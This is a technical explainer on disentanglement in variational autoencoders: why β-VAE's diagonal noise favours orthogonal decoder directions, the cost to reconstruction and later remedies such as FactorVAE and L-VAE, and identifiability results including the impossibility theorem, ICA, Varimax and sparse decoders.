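The same reasoning works for any number of latent dimensions d. With the product of the σⱼ fixed, the error is smallest when σⱼ‖cⱼ‖ is the same for every dimension. Its value is then

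d (Πⱼ σⱼ² ‖cⱼ‖²)^(1/d),

which depends on the axes only through the product of the column lengths. The columns form the edges of a slanted box, and rotating the latent space does not change the box's volume. The product of the edge lengths is never less than the volume, and it equals the volume only when all edges meet at right angles. The lowest error therefore requires orthogonal columns, meaning columns at right angles to one another.

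PCA's columns are orthogonal too. Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021) prove in *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures* that, for a simplified objective, a linear VAE finds PCA's individual directions, apart from their order and sign. An ordinary linear autoencoder finds only the subspace that those directions span. This explains why the Gaussian VAE with a linear decoder learned the principal components of photograph patches. In a nonlinear decoder, the columns can be orthogonal at every point and still represent different pixel patterns in different parts of the latent space.

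The proof optimises the noise and the local rotation while keeping the rest of the model fixed. It shows a pressure towards orthogonal columns, but not that training always reaches them. The result holds for any β, including 1, if the latent dimensions divide clearly into precise and unused ones. In Rolínek and colleagues' tests, a very small β made the pressure negligible, and a very large β left fewer active dimensions than generative factors.

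### What happens without diagonal covariance?

Rolínek and colleagues checked the explanation by training a beta-VAE with full covariance. They measured how far the decoder's locally orthogonal directions were from the latent axes, with 0 meaning perfect alignment. The table compares the models to a decoder with random weights. The two synthetic datasets embed a square in three or six dimensions.

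| Dataset | Beta-VAE | VAE | Autoencoder | Full covariance | Random decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 0.76 | 1.08 | 1.62 | 1.73 | 1.86 |
| Synthetic, linear | 0.00 | – | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.79 |
| Synthetic, nonlinear | 0.18 | – | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.89 |
| Handwritten digits | – | 1.59 | 1.83 | 1.93 | 2.11 |
| Clothing | – | 1.36 | 1.87 | 2.02 | 2.11 |

With full covariance, the models aligned about as poorly as plain autoencoders, which have no noise and no KL term. Among repeated runs of the same beta-VAE on dSprites, those with better alignment also separated the factors better. But diagonal covariance does not guarantee alignment. On handwritten digits, the VAE's alignment was closer to the random decoder's than to perfect alignment.

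Simon and colleagues ran a related test on dSprites and on 3DShapes, a set of rendered scenes. They replaced the encoder's diagonal Gaussian with a normalising flow, which can represent many more distributions, and left the prior and the training procedure unchanged. All five disentanglement scores fell on both datasets. One of them, the mutual information gap, fell from 0.107 to 0.044 on dSprites and from 0.228 to 0.062 on 3DShapes, averaged over ten runs. If independence alone separated the factors, the more flexible encoder should have raised the scores, because it can match the prior more closely.

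The scores varied widely between runs, and a flow changes more than the covariance of the noise, but both experiments support the same conclusion. They also suggest that total correlation, which some later models penalise directly, does not fully explain separation.

### The gap between the ELBO and the likelihood

Reizinger, Gresele and colleagues (2022), in *Embrace the Gap*, derived the same preference without treating the decoder as linear. They studied decoders whose output noise is close to zero. When the decoder's columns are not orthogonal, the true distribution of the latent values behind x is tilted, and a Gaussian with diagonal covariance cannot match it. As the output noise shrinks, the resulting gap between log p(x) and the ELBO approaches

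Σⱼ log ‖cⱼ‖ − log |det J|,

where J is the Jacobian and |det J| is the volume of the box that its columns form. The gap is thus the logarithm of the product of the column lengths divided by the volume. For the linear decoder above, using the area between its two columns as the volume, it is 0.06 nats with the original axes, 0.82 nats after the 45° rotation and zero when the columns are orthogonal. Training on the ELBO therefore has the same effect as training on the exact likelihood with a penalty on non-orthogonal columns.

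The theorem assumes that the data have as many dimensions as the code, which is untrue of images. Reizinger and colleagues nevertheless trained an ordinary VAE on images of simple shapes. In their best model, each latent dimension had a correlation of 0.93 to 0.996 with one of four factors: horizontal position, vertical position, size and colour. They left out shape and rotation, which are known to cause difficulties. The theory also extends to beta-VAE if β times the variance of the output noise is close to zero, but Reizinger and colleagues leave open whether models in common use meet that condition.

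Allen's analysis does not need the output noise to be small. For a Gaussian decoder with variance τ², the best covariance matrix Σ for the encoder's noise satisfies

Σ⁻¹ = I + E[JᵀJ − R] / βτ².

I is the identity matrix, and R depends on the decoder's curvature and the remaining reconstruction error. The entries of JᵀJ are the dot products of J's columns, so its off-diagonal entries are zero when those columns are orthogonal. An encoder with diagonal covariance can satisfy the equation only if the off-diagonal entries on the right-hand side are zero, so training favours decoders that make them zero.

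The formula suggests that β helps by increasing the noise σ. If we ignore R, a dimension with ‖cⱼ‖²/τ² = 99 has σ = 0.10 at β = 1 and about 0.20 at β = 4. The average E covers the region that the noise reaches, so a larger β favours orthogonal columns across a wider part of the latent space. It also makes the regions around different images overlap, which keeps their axes consistent. Allen trained VAEs on dSprites and found that separation broadly improved with β when the covariance was diagonal, but showed no clear trend when it was full.

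The formula may also explain why separation is unreliable. Only the average has to be diagonal, so positive inner products between columns of J at some points can cancel negative ones at others. The off-diagonal entries of JᵀJ can also cancel those of R.

The link between noise and columns also suggests ways to design other codes. *On Implicit Regularization in β-VAEs (2020)* proposes imposing structure on the decoder, with little computation, by choosing which entries of Σ⁻¹ must be zero. For example, allowing correlated noise between dimensions 1 and 2, but not between either of them and dimension 3, would encourage the decoder to separate dimensions 1 and 2 from dimension 3 but not from each other.

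### Orthogonal columns can leave a choice

Orthogonality does not always determine the latent dimensions. A model could describe a blob's position by its horizontal and vertical coordinates, or by its distance and angle from the centre of the image. In both cases, the two dimensions move the blob at right angles to each other. Allen therefore also requires the length of each column to depend only on the value of its own latent dimension. Distance and angle fail this condition because the same change in angle moves the blob further when it is far from the centre.

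Two latent dimensions with equal influence create another ambiguity, because orthogonal columns of the same length remain orthogonal and equal in length after any rotation. Rolínek and colleagues showed this by training a linear beta-VAE on a square embedded in three dimensions. When the sides were equal, the latent axes pointed in arbitrary directions and the average disentanglement score was 0.51. Stretching one side to 1.2 times the length of the other raised the score to 0.76, and a ratio of 1.5 raised it to 0.98.

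The blob dataset has the same symmetry, because moving a round blob sideways or upwards changes the image by the same amount. A nonlinear decoder can break this symmetry with help from the prior. If the blobs are spread evenly over a square, a model can fit their positions to the Gaussian prior by stretching the horizontal and vertical coordinates separately. One unit along a latent dimension then moves the blob further near the middle of its range than near the edge. For a blob at the top centre of the image, the decoder's Jacobian column for horizontal movement is therefore longer than the one for vertical movement, and rotating the latent axes would make the columns no longer orthogonal. In this case, the prior and the diagonal covariance together select the axes, as Simon and colleagues argue they do in VAEs generally.

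### Separation follows the pixels

This mechanism depends on how much each direction changes the reconstruction, not on human categories, and a factor that people care about may change very little. Suppose a cloud darkens 4,000 pixels of a street scene by 0.1 each, while a traffic light changes 20 pixels by 0.8 each. The squared change is 40 for the cloud and 12.8 for the traffic light, so a model with limited capacity would encode the cloud first. Higgins and colleagues observed that raising β could remove factors that alter only a few pixels. A different measure of error, such as one that gives more weight to the pixels around the traffic light, could produce different latent dimensions from the same images.

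A latent dimension that explains variation in many pixels can also combine attributes that people consider separate. On photographs of faces, one of Higgins and colleagues' latent dimensions changed both age and gender, turning an elderly man into a younger woman. Conversely, their dSprites model used two latent dimensions for rotation, which appeared to encode the sine and cosine of the angle. The values of both dimensions repeated every 180° for ovals and every 90° for squares, because those rotations leave the image unchanged.

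Zietlow and colleagues tested how much beta-VAE's success depends on the choice of images. They argue that in dSprites and 3DShapes, the generative factors happen to lie along the directions that explain the most local variation. They altered every image to add a little variation along other directions while preserving all the factors. The disentanglement scores of the leading VAE-based models fell drastically. Permutation contrastive learning, which is not a VAE, performed as well as before. The factors could therefore still be recovered from the altered images, although this method also uses the order of images in a sequence, which the VAEs do not receive.

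## What does beta-VAE cost in reconstruction, and can the cost be reduced?

Beta-VAE prioritizes the directions that change the most pixels, so raising β removes detail in a predictable order. Linear models show this most clearly because they have an exact solution at every β, which *Multi-Rate VAE* (Bae, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) sets out step by step.

### A model that can be solved by hand

Suppose the data have three independent Gaussian components with variances 4, 1 and 0.25. The VAE has three latent dimensions and a linear decoder with its noise variance fixed at 0.1. Raising β is equivalent to raising this noise variance, so a model with β = 4 has the same best solution as an ordinary VAE with a noise variance of 0.4. We write ν = 0.1β for the effective noise variance.

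Bae and colleagues' solution assumes a noise variance of 1, so ν replaces their β here. A component with variance v above ν gets a decoder weight of √(v − ν), while a component with variance below ν gets a weight of zero and drops out of the code. Each remaining component adds ν to the expected squared error and ½ log(v/ν) to the KL term. Of this error, ν²/v arises because the decoder shrinks the component towards its average, and the rest comes from the encoder's sampling noise. A dropped component adds its whole variance to the error and nothing to the KL term.

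| β | ν | Components kept | Squared error | KL term (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 4, 1 and 0.25 | 0.30 | 3.45 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 4 and 1 | 1.05 | 1.61 |
| 20 | 2 | 4 | 3.25 | 0.35 |

The model loses 6% of the total variance of 5.25 at β = 1, 20% at β = 4 and 62% at β = 20. The smallest component disappears once β reaches 2.5, the next at 10 and the largest at 40. This order depends only on variance, so a component that matters to people can disappear first.

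Raising β reduces the accuracy with which the remaining components are reconstructed, but this loss can be reversed. The encoder's mean for each remaining component is still an exact multiple of that component, so a new decoder trained on the means, without sampling noise, could reconstruct it perfectly. The mean for a dropped component is always zero, so no decoder can recover it.

Nonlinear models have no such formula, but a higher β still can't reduce the reconstruction error on the training data if training finds the best model each time. Let D₁ and R₁ be the negative log-likelihood and KL term of the best model at β₁, and D₂ and R₂ those of the best model at a larger β₂. Each model is at least as good as the other at its own β, so

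D₁ + β₁R₁ ≤ D₂ + β₁R₂ and D₂ + β₂R₂ ≤ D₁ + β₂R₁.

Adding the two inequalities gives R₂ ≤ R₁, and the first then gives D₁ ≤ D₂. If a published table shows error falling as β rises, the cause must be imperfect training, how the researchers selected their runs, or a difference between training and test data.

### What the KL term penalises

Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, trace the cost to the KL term itself. Averaged over the dataset, it equals

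I(x; z) + KL(q(z) ‖ p(z)).

The first part is the mutual information between the input and the code, which measures how much information the latent values carry about the image. The second part measures how far q(z), the distribution of latent values over the whole dataset, is from the prior. Reducing the second part makes the latent dimensions more independent, which is the goal. But beta-VAE multiplies both parts by β, so raising β also increases the penalty on information the decoder needs.

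The hand-solved model is an extreme case because its latent values follow the standard Gaussian prior exactly at every β. The second part of the KL term is therefore zero, and the whole term is information about the input. Raising β from 1 to 4 removes 1.8 nats of that information without making the latent dimensions any more independent.

In general the second part can be split again, because the prior treats the latent dimensions as independent:

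KL(q(z) ‖ p(z)) = KL(q(z) ‖ Πⱼ q(zⱼ)) + Σⱼ KL(q(zⱼ) ‖ p(zⱼ)).

The first term on the right is the total correlation, and the second measures how far each latent dimension's own distribution is from the prior. For example, two Gaussian latent dimensions with a correlation of 0.8 have a total correlation of 0.51 nats.

### Penalising only dependence

Kim and Mnih's model, FactorVAE, keeps the ordinary ELBO and subtracts γ times the total correlation. Calculating the total correlation exactly would require a pass through the whole dataset at every training step, because q(z) combines the encoder's distributions for all the images. FactorVAE estimates it in three steps:

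1. Encode a batch of images and draw their latent values.
2. Encode a second batch and shuffle each latent dimension separately across its images, which breaks any dependence between dimensions.
3. Train a second network, the discriminator, to tell shuffled codes from unshuffled ones.

If P is the discriminator's probability that a code is unshuffled, the average of log(P/(1 − P)) over unshuffled codes estimates the total correlation. The estimate was consistently too low in Kim and Mnih's tests. But the true total correlation still fell during training, and fell further with a larger γ, so the estimate was good enough to guide the model.

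On dSprites, FactorVAE separated the factors better than beta-VAE at the same reconstruction error. On a scale where 1 is perfect, its best average score over ten runs was about 0.82, with γ = 40, compared with 0.73 for beta-VAE with β = 4. Both had a reconstruction error (negative log-likelihood) of about 45 nats. Kim and Mnih designed the score themselves. Neither model reliably captured the type of shape.

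On 3DShapes, the two models' best average scores were similar, but FactorVAE had the lower negative log-likelihood, at 3,515 nats against 3,570. As with gene counts, the percentage difference (1.5%) may understate the improvement. This is because the decoder treats each colour value between 0 and 1 as a probability, so a value of 0.5 adds 0.69 nats to the negative log-likelihood even if the prediction is exact.

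Chen and colleagues' β-TCVAE, also from 2018, splits the KL term into the same three parts (mutual information, total correlation and the separate divergences from the prior) and gives each its own weight. *L-VAE* (Mogultay Ozcan, Kalkan and Yarman-Vural, 2025) points out that β-TCVAE optimises the same function as FactorVAE but estimates the total correlation differently. β-TCVAE estimates it from the training batch, without a discriminator. The two objectives match when the total correlation has a weight of 1 + γ and the other two parts have a weight of 1.

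FactorVAE and β-TCVAE also score similarly on disentanglement. *Denoising Multi-β VAE* (Uppal, Takida and colleagues, 2025) compared them using the mutual information gap, which doesn't measure reconstruction accuracy. On 3DShapes, FactorVAE scored 0.411 and β-TCVAE 0.406, and both varied widely between runs. FactorVAE did better on images of cars (0.128 against 0.080), and β-TCVAE was slightly ahead on photographs of a robot arm (0.108 against 0.098).

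A low total correlation does not guarantee meaningful dimensions. Kim and Mnih note that it is zero for a code that carries no information, so they compare scores at equal reconstruction error. In the hand-solved model, total correlation is zero at every β, so FactorVAE's penalty would have nothing to reduce.

### Raising the capacity during training

Another remedy keeps the whole KL term but uses the rising target from the dSprites experiment with known factors in beta-VAE. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* raises this target from 0 to 25 nats over 100,000 steps for dSprites, and to 50 nats for photographs of faces.

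In the hand-solved model, a rising target would add the components to the code one at a time. The code would contain only the largest component until the target reached 0.69 nats, when the second would enter. The third would enter at 2.08 nats. By 3.45 nats the squared error would fall to 0.30, the same as in the ordinary VAE. The schedule therefore need not make reconstruction permanently worse, but it depends on the latent dimensions staying separate as the capacity grows.

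They appeared to do so on a coloured version of dSprites. Latent traversals showed separate dimensions for vertical position, horizontal position, size, shape and rotation, and three more for colour. The other two of the ten dimensions were unused. The reconstructions were hard to tell from the originals by eye, and the paper claims that the schedule removes the earlier trade-off in accuracy. It supports this claim with pictures, but gives no error values or disentanglement scores to compare the schedule with a fixed β.

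Mogultay Ozcan and colleagues tested a related method, ControlVAE, which automatically adjusts β during training to bring the KL term to a chosen target, in this case 18 nats. On dSprites, its squared error was 28.0, compared with 12.5 for an ordinary VAE and 25.0 for beta-VAE with β = 2, but it had the highest mutual information gap of the models tested, at 0.34. On Isaac3D, a set of rendered kitchen scenes with nine generative factors, its error was twice the ordinary VAE's and its mutual information gap was lower than beta-VAE's.

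A target of 18 nats may have been too low for these images, especially the kitchen scenes. Controlling the KL term evidently doesn't eliminate the loss of reconstruction accuracy if the final target is too low, and it is difficult to know how high the target should be without labels.

### Letting the model learn β

Mogultay Ozcan and colleagues' own model, L-VAE, learns the weights of both terms along with the networks. Its loss has the form

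L/a + KL/b + a + b,

where L is the reconstruction loss and a and b are learned positive numbers. The last two terms stop the model from making a and b very large, which would remove both penalties. Multiplying the first two terms by a gives L + (a/b) KL, so the learned β is a/b.

For a given L, the sum L/a + a is smallest when a = √L, and likewise b = √KL, so the learned β tends towards √(L/KL). This value depends on the relative size of the two losses, and rescaling the pixels would change it. Nothing in the objective measures whether the latent dimensions match the generative factors.

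The table compares L-VAE with an ordinary VAE and the better of two beta-VAEs (β = 2 and β = 4). It gives each model's squared error, Kim and Mnih's FactorVAE score, and the mutual information gap (MIG). MPI3D contains photographs of objects on a robot arm, and Falcor3D shows a living room under different lighting. Errors are comparable only within a dataset.

| Dataset | Model | β | Squared error | FactorVAE score | MIG |
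|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | VAE | 1 | 12.46 | 0.62 | 0.11 |
| | Beta-VAE | 2 | 25.04 | 0.74 | 0.30 |
| | L-VAE | 1.39 | 21.14 | 0.77 | 0.30 |
| MPI3D | VAE | 1 | 11.21 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| | Beta-VAE | 2 | 15.31 | 0.44 | 0.16 |
| | L-VAE | 1.05 | 10.79 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Falcor3D | VAE | 1 | 215.03 | 0.42 | 0.04 |
| | Beta-VAE | 4 | 105.17 | 0.61 | 0.07 |
| | L-VAE | 2.34 | 97.97 | 0.47 | 0.05 |
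| Isaac3D | VAE | 1 | 13.37 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| | Beta-VAE | 2 | 17.08 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| | L-VAE | 0.95 | 12.97 | 0.61 | 0.17 |

L-VAE had a lower error than beta-VAE on all four datasets. On dSprites and MPI3D it also matched or beat beta-VAE on both scores. But its error on dSprites was 70% higher than the ordinary VAE's.

On Falcor3D, raising β from 1 to 4 halved the squared error. In theory, this cannot happen on the training data if training finds the best model at each β. Mogultay Ozcan and colleagues chose each model's batch size and training length by a disentanglement score, without considering reconstruction error, so the ordinary VAE (β = 1) in the table may be a poor one.

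Their most surprising finding is that lower values of β, including values below 1, tended to give both a lower error and a higher disentanglement score on MPI3D and Isaac3D in a search over many training settings. L-VAE's β went below 1 only on Isaac3D, where it settled at 0.95. That is too close to 1 to reveal much about small values, and L-VAE beat beta-VAE there on three of six measures and lost on the other three.

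The L-VAE paper also tested whether learning β during training matters by training beta-VAEs with β fixed at L-VAE's final value. It concludes that fixing β raised the reconstruction error, but the error it reports was lower on three of the four datasets. On dSprites, fixing β lowered both the error (from 21.14 to 18.13) and the mutual information gap (from 0.30 to 0.16). On Falcor3D, the fixed version had almost the same error and a much better FactorVAE score (0.65 against 0.47). Learning β is a convenient way to find a moderate value, but these results don't show that it reliably improves the trade-off.

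### Restoring detail with a diffusion model

Uppal and colleagues use a second model to restore the detail that a high β removes. They first train a single VAE for a range of β values, with β as an extra input to both the encoder and the decoder. Their objective weights the log-likelihood by 1 − β and the KL term by β, so β = 0 corresponds to a plain autoencoder and β = 0.5 to an ordinary VAE. They then train a diffusion model, which removes noise in small steps, to convert the latent values for a high β into those for β = 0. The decoder generates the final image from the converted values.

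They tested the model on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. They measured disentanglement with the total AUROC difference, which measures how distinctly single latent dimensions capture labelled attributes. They measured image quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower when the generated images are more realistic.

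| Model | Total AUROC difference | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Beta-VAE | 0.088 | 99.8 |
| DisDiff | 0.305 | 18.3 |
| Denoising multi-β VAE | 0.378 | 17.9 |

The new model was far better than beta-VAE on both measures. It also separated the attributes better than DisDiff, an earlier diffusion model designed for disentanglement, and its image quality was similar to DisDiff's.

An image can look realistic without being an accurate reconstruction. The hand-solved model at β = 4 loses the component with variance 0.25 and predicts its average instead, which leaves an expected squared error of 0.25. A generative model could instead draw a random value with the right variance. Its outputs would then have the same statistics as the data, but the expected squared error would double to 0.5. Similarly, a diffusion model can add sharp detail that was not in the original photograph. Uppal and colleagues observe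 that images decoded from codes with a smaller β stay closer to the originals because those codes retain more information.

The model also did well on simpler datasets, with a mutual information gap of 0.422 on 3DShapes. Uppal and colleagues searched 500 values of β for the best one on each dataset. The best value for 3DShapes was 0.42 on their scale, equivalent to a weight of 0.42/0.58, or 0.72, in the usual beta-VAE objective. This is a second case in which the best weight was below 1, but the two scales are not strictly comparable because their decoder also learns its noise variance.

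It is less clear why the latent dimensions separate at all in this model. The encoder adds the same amount of noise to every latent dimension, which removes the preference for particular axes that unequal noise creates in an ordinary VAE. The networks' design may still favour some axes, and searching so many values of β may also have raised the scores.

### Rewarding varied latent values

*Soft-Constrained Optimization of Latent Space in Variational Autoencoders* (Shi, 2026) adds a term that rewards latent dimensions for taking a wide range of values across the dataset, as measured by entropy. The information in the code equals the entropy of the latent values minus the entropy of the encoder's noise. Because the KL term limits changes in the noise entropy, raising the entropy of the latent values should leave more room for information. But entropy can rise without any gain in information.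 For example, doubling both the means and the noise adds 0.69 nats of entropy to every latent dimension but doesn't make the images easier to distinguish.

Shi tested the method on dSprites, using cross-entropy (a negative log-likelihood) as the reconstruction error. Some versions set a minimum target for the entropy, and some used a tuned weight on the new term.

| Model | Reconstruction error | Beta-VAE score | FactorVAE score |
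|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 31.2 | 0.573 | 0.745 |
| VAE with entropy term | 19.5 | 0.527 | 0.712 |
| Beta-VAE (β = 4) | 29.7 | 0.508 | 0.847 |
| Beta-VAE with entropy term | 35.2 | 0.486 | 0.891 |
| Beta-VAE with entropy term, tuned weight and minimum | 28.5 | 0.512 | 0.845 |

The entropy term reduced the ordinary VAE's error by 38%, but both disentanglement scores fell. Adding the term to beta-VAE produced the highest FactorVAE score in the study but raised the error. The tuned version with a minimum came closest to improving the error and both scores, with a 4% lower error and almost unchanged scores.

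All these figures come from a single random seed. The beta-VAE with β = 4 had a lower error than the ordinary VAE, again the reverse of what ideal training would produce, so differences of one or two nats in this table mean little. The 38% reduction is much larger, but without repeated runs we can't tell how much of it the entropy term caused.

### Is the trade-off a law?

Information theory does impose a limit on reconstruction. If H is the entropy of the data, D the negative log-likelihood and R the KL term, Bae and colleagues give the relation

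H − D ≤ I(x; z) ≤ R.

D + R therefore cannot be less than H. A model at this limit can lower its KL term by one nat only if its negative log-likelihood rises by at least one nat. The hand-solved model reaches the limit at β = 1. At every β, its squared error is also the lowest possible for the amount of information in its code, by a classical result on compressing Gaussian signals.

This law relates reconstruction to information and does not involve disentanglement. Rotating the latent space of the hand-solved model, along with the encoder's noise, would mix its components without changing the error or the KL term. The generative factors of dSprites determine every pixel, so a code with a separate dimension for each factor could be perfectly disentangled and still reconstruct the images almost exactly. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* came close to this at 23.8 nats when the researchers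 supplied the true factors.

The trade-off between disentanglement and reconstruction therefore depends on the objective. Beta-VAE separates factors by restricting information, which raises the reconstruction error. FactorVAE's results on dSprites are the clearest evidence that another objective can do better, because FactorVAE improved the average disentanglement score over ten runs without increasing the reconstruction error.

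Trained models also tend to fall short of the best trade-off they could reach. Bae and colleagues built a VAE that learns the solutions for all values of β in one training run by rescaling each layer according to β. On Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters, they compared the best setting of this model with the separately trained beta-VAE that had the best ELBO. The two had almost the same number of parameters. The new model had a lower negative log-likelihood (73.4 nats, against 76.1) and a slightly lower KL term (34.4, against 35.0). Better training can therefore reduce reconstruction error without passing more information through the latent code.

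The limit is harder to avoid with photographs. A face's age, pose and lighting don't determine the position of every strand of hair. If a code contains only a few nameable factors, the reconstruction has to blur such details or use a generative model to fill in plausible ones that differ from the original. Extra latent dimensions could record the hair accurately, but people would have more dimensions to interpret, and many might not match anything they could name.

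## Can meaningful dimensions be found from unlabelled data?

Two models can reconstruct equally well, pass the same amount of information through the code and still have different latent dimensions. Unlabelled data alone do not determine which model has the meaningful ones. Finding the meaningful dimensions requires either a built-in restriction that happens to suit the data or extra information about how the data arose.

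### Rotating two Gaussian dimensions

Suppose a dataset contains images of a disc, and a perfectly disentangled model has two latent dimensions, z₁ for the disc's size and z₂ for its brightness. Under the prior, both are standard Gaussian and independent. Turning the axes by 45° gives two new dimensions,

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2.

u₁ and u₂ each have variance ½ + ½ = 1, and their covariance is ½(1 − 1) = 0. Since they are jointly Gaussian, zero covariance makes them independent, so they have the same prior distribution as z₁ and z₂.

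As with the rotated face model, a second decoder can undo the rotation and draw the same discs, so log p(x) is the same for both models on any dataset. But in the rotated model, a step along u₁ makes the disc larger and brighter, and a step along u₂ makes it smaller and brighter. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) uses this argument to show that ordinary VAEs are not identifiable, meaning that the data do not determine their latent dimensions.

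### What rotation does to a table of loadings

A linear decoder has the same problem, as Moran and Aragam (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning*, explain. For any rotation matrix P,

(WP)(Pᵀz) = Wz,

and Pᵀz is standard Gaussian if z is. The rotated table of loadings WP therefore fits the data exactly as well as W.

For example, suppose genes A, B and C belong to one gene program, D, E and F belong to another, and G belongs to both. All other genes have loadings of zero. The table gives the true loadings and the loadings after a 45° rotation.

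| Genes | True dimension 1 | True dimension 2 | Rotated dimension 1 | Rotated dimension 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| D, E, F | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| G | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |

A biologist who saw only the rotated loadings would probably report one program of seven genes, led by G, and a second that sets A, B and C against D, E and F. The argument also applies to LDVAE with Gaussian latent values. LDVAE adds a softmax and a count distribution, but the latent values affect the counts only through the genes' scores, which rotation doesn't change. The argument doesn't apply to the logistic-normal version, because its latent values are no longer Gaussian when they reach the decoder.

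Rotating the loadings doesn't change the variance of the log-ratio between two genes' shares, which is Σⱼ (wᵢⱼ − wₖⱼ)². In both versions of the table, this variance is 2 for genes A and D and 0 for A and B. LDVAE's loadings are therefore better evidence that A and B vary together than that they belong to a program separate from D, E and F.

The encoder's diagonal covariance can make training settle on one of the tied sets of columns, but it may be the wrong set. In a linear VAE with Gaussian outputs, it leads to PCA's individual directions, as *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse* (2019) also shows. In this example those are the rotated columns, which are orthogonal, whereas the true columns have a dot product of 1 because they share gene G.

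### The impossibility theorem

With a flexible decoder, the problem extends well beyond Gaussian priors. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) considered any prior with two or more independent latent dimensions. They proved that the latent values can be scrambled in infinitely many ways that make every new dimension depend on every old one but leave the distribution of the values unchanged. For every disentangled model, there is therefore an entangled one that generates the same data, and a method that uses only the data cannot distinguish them.

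The proof constructs the scrambling in four steps:

1. Replace each latent value with its percentile under the prior. The percentiles are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1.
2. Convert each percentile to the value at that percentile of a standard Gaussian.
3. Rotate the Gaussian values in a way that mixes every dimension into every other.
4. Undo step 2 and then step 1.

Step 3 leaves the Gaussian distribution unchanged, so step 4 returns values with the original distribution. For example, suppose two latent values are uniform between 0 and 1, and start at the point (0.9, 0.5). Converting to Gaussian values gives (1.28, 0), rotating by 45° gives (0.91, −0.91), and converting back gives (0.82, 0.18). If the first latent value falls from 0.9 to 0.7 and the second stays at 0.5, the scrambled point moves to (0.64, 0.36), so changing one latent value changes both scrambled coordinates.

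Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) stress in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that the negative result holds even with infinite data. Khemakhem and colleagues extend it to every prior that is the same for all data points, so allowing the latent dimensions to depend on each other does not help.

The theorem shows that an entangled alternative always exists, but not that training will find it. A decoder that has to undo the scrambling may be harder to learn. The ELBO also depends on the encoder as well as on the data's distribution, so two models that generate the same data can have different ELBOs. Locatello and colleagues conclude that disentanglement without labels requires suitable inductive biases, meaning built-in tendencies to favour some solutions over others. Zietlow and colleagues' altered images showed that these biases must also match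 the dataset. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models and found no reliable way to identify the disentangled ones without labels.

### Non-Gaussian sources and a linear decoder

Unless the latent values are Gaussian, the scrambling in the theorem is nonlinear, and a linear decoder can't undo it. Independent component analysis (ICA) uses this fact. It assumes that the data are a linear mixture of independent, non-Gaussian sources, and looks for the directions that make the recovered sources independent.

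Two independent sources that are uniform between −1 and 1 fill a square. Rotating the axes by 45° turns the square into a diamond. The new coordinates are still uncorrelated, but they are not independent, because when one reaches its maximum of 1.41 the other must be 0. ICA can use this dependence to rule out the rotated axes. If the sources were Gaussian, the cloud of points would be round and the rotated coordinates would still be independent, so ICA could not rule them out. Moran and Aragam trace this difference to Maxwell's theorem that independent variables can keep the same joint distribution under every rotation only if they are Gaussian.

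Another approach, Varimax (1958), chooses the rotation that maximises the variance of the squared loadings within each column, summed over the columns. This makes large loadings larger and small ones smaller. In the seven-gene example, Varimax selects the true columns, whereas PCA selects the rotated ones. *Causal Representation Learning in Temporal Data via Single-Parent Decoding* (2024) notes that Earth scientists and others use Varimax after PCA, and that experts often recognise the rotated dimensions as important sources of variation. Moran and Aragam report that statisticians only recently proved that Varimax after PCA recovers the true dimensions if their distribution has heavy tails of a particular kind.

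A biologist could apply Varimax to LDVAE's loadings after training and rotate the latent values to match, without changing the predictions. But Varimax is designed to produce columns with few large loadings, so the result could be misleading if each real program involves most of the genes.

An older remedy requires the top of the loading matrix to be lower triangular, with positive entries on its diagonal. The first gene can then load only on the first latent dimension, the second gene only on the first two, and so on. This rules out every rotation, but it gives the first few genes a special role in defining the dimensions, even though the order of the genes may be arbitrary.

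These methods usually fix the form of the latent distribution or assume something about its shape. Cui and Xu (2026), in *Identifiability of Latent Variable Models with Flexible Latent Distributions*, studied a model that has to learn the distribution from yes-or-no data. The probability of each "yes" is a fixed nonlinear function of a weighted sum of the latent values. They proved that, for almost every set of weights, slightly different weights with a different latent distribution produce exactly the same data.

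The ambiguity is small, however, and with p observed variables it shrinks in proportion to exp(−c(log p)²) for some positive constant c, faster than any power of p. This result should reassure people who fit flexible priors to data with many variables, but it does not solve the rotation problem, because Cui and Xu's measure of the difference between two sets of weights ignores rotation. They suggest methods such as Varimax for choosing the axes.

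### Outputs that depend on a single dimension

Genes A, B and C in the example depend on only one latent dimension. In *Identifiable Deep Generative Models via Sparse Decoding*, Moran, Sridhar and colleagues (2021) call such outputs anchor features and prove that they can make the dimensions identifiable even when the decoder is nonlinear. Their sparse VAE gives each output its own set of weights, which multiply the latent values before they enter the decoder network. Training pushes most of these weights towards zero, so the model learns which dimensions each output depends on. Masked decoders such as VEGA take this information from published gene sets instead.

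The proof makes three main assumptions:

- Every latent dimension has at least two anchor features, which depend on it through the same function.
- Two anchors for the same dimension covary more strongly with each other than with any output that is not an anchor for it.
- The variance of each dimension is greater than its covariance with any other.

The last assumption would fail for news articles if every article about sport also discussed politics, because the data would then not distinguish the two topics. Weaker correlations between the latent dimensions are allowed. The anchors don't have to be known in advance, because with infinite data the covariances show which outputs are anchors. The dimensions can still be reordered and separately rescaled, but the assumptions rule out a rotation because it would make every anchor depend on several dimensions.

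In simulations with two true factors, the sparse VAE recovered them better than an ordinary VAE at every level of correlation tested, although its results worsened once the correlation exceeded 0.4. Sparsity did not reduce accuracy on real data. On film ratings, the negative log-likelihood on held-out data was 170.9 for the sparse VAE, 175.9 for an ordinary VAE and 178.2 for beta-VAE with β = 2. On 3,005 cells from the mouse cortex, a classifier predicted cell types from the sparse VAE's latent values with 0.95 accuracy, compared with 0.94 for the ordinary VAE.

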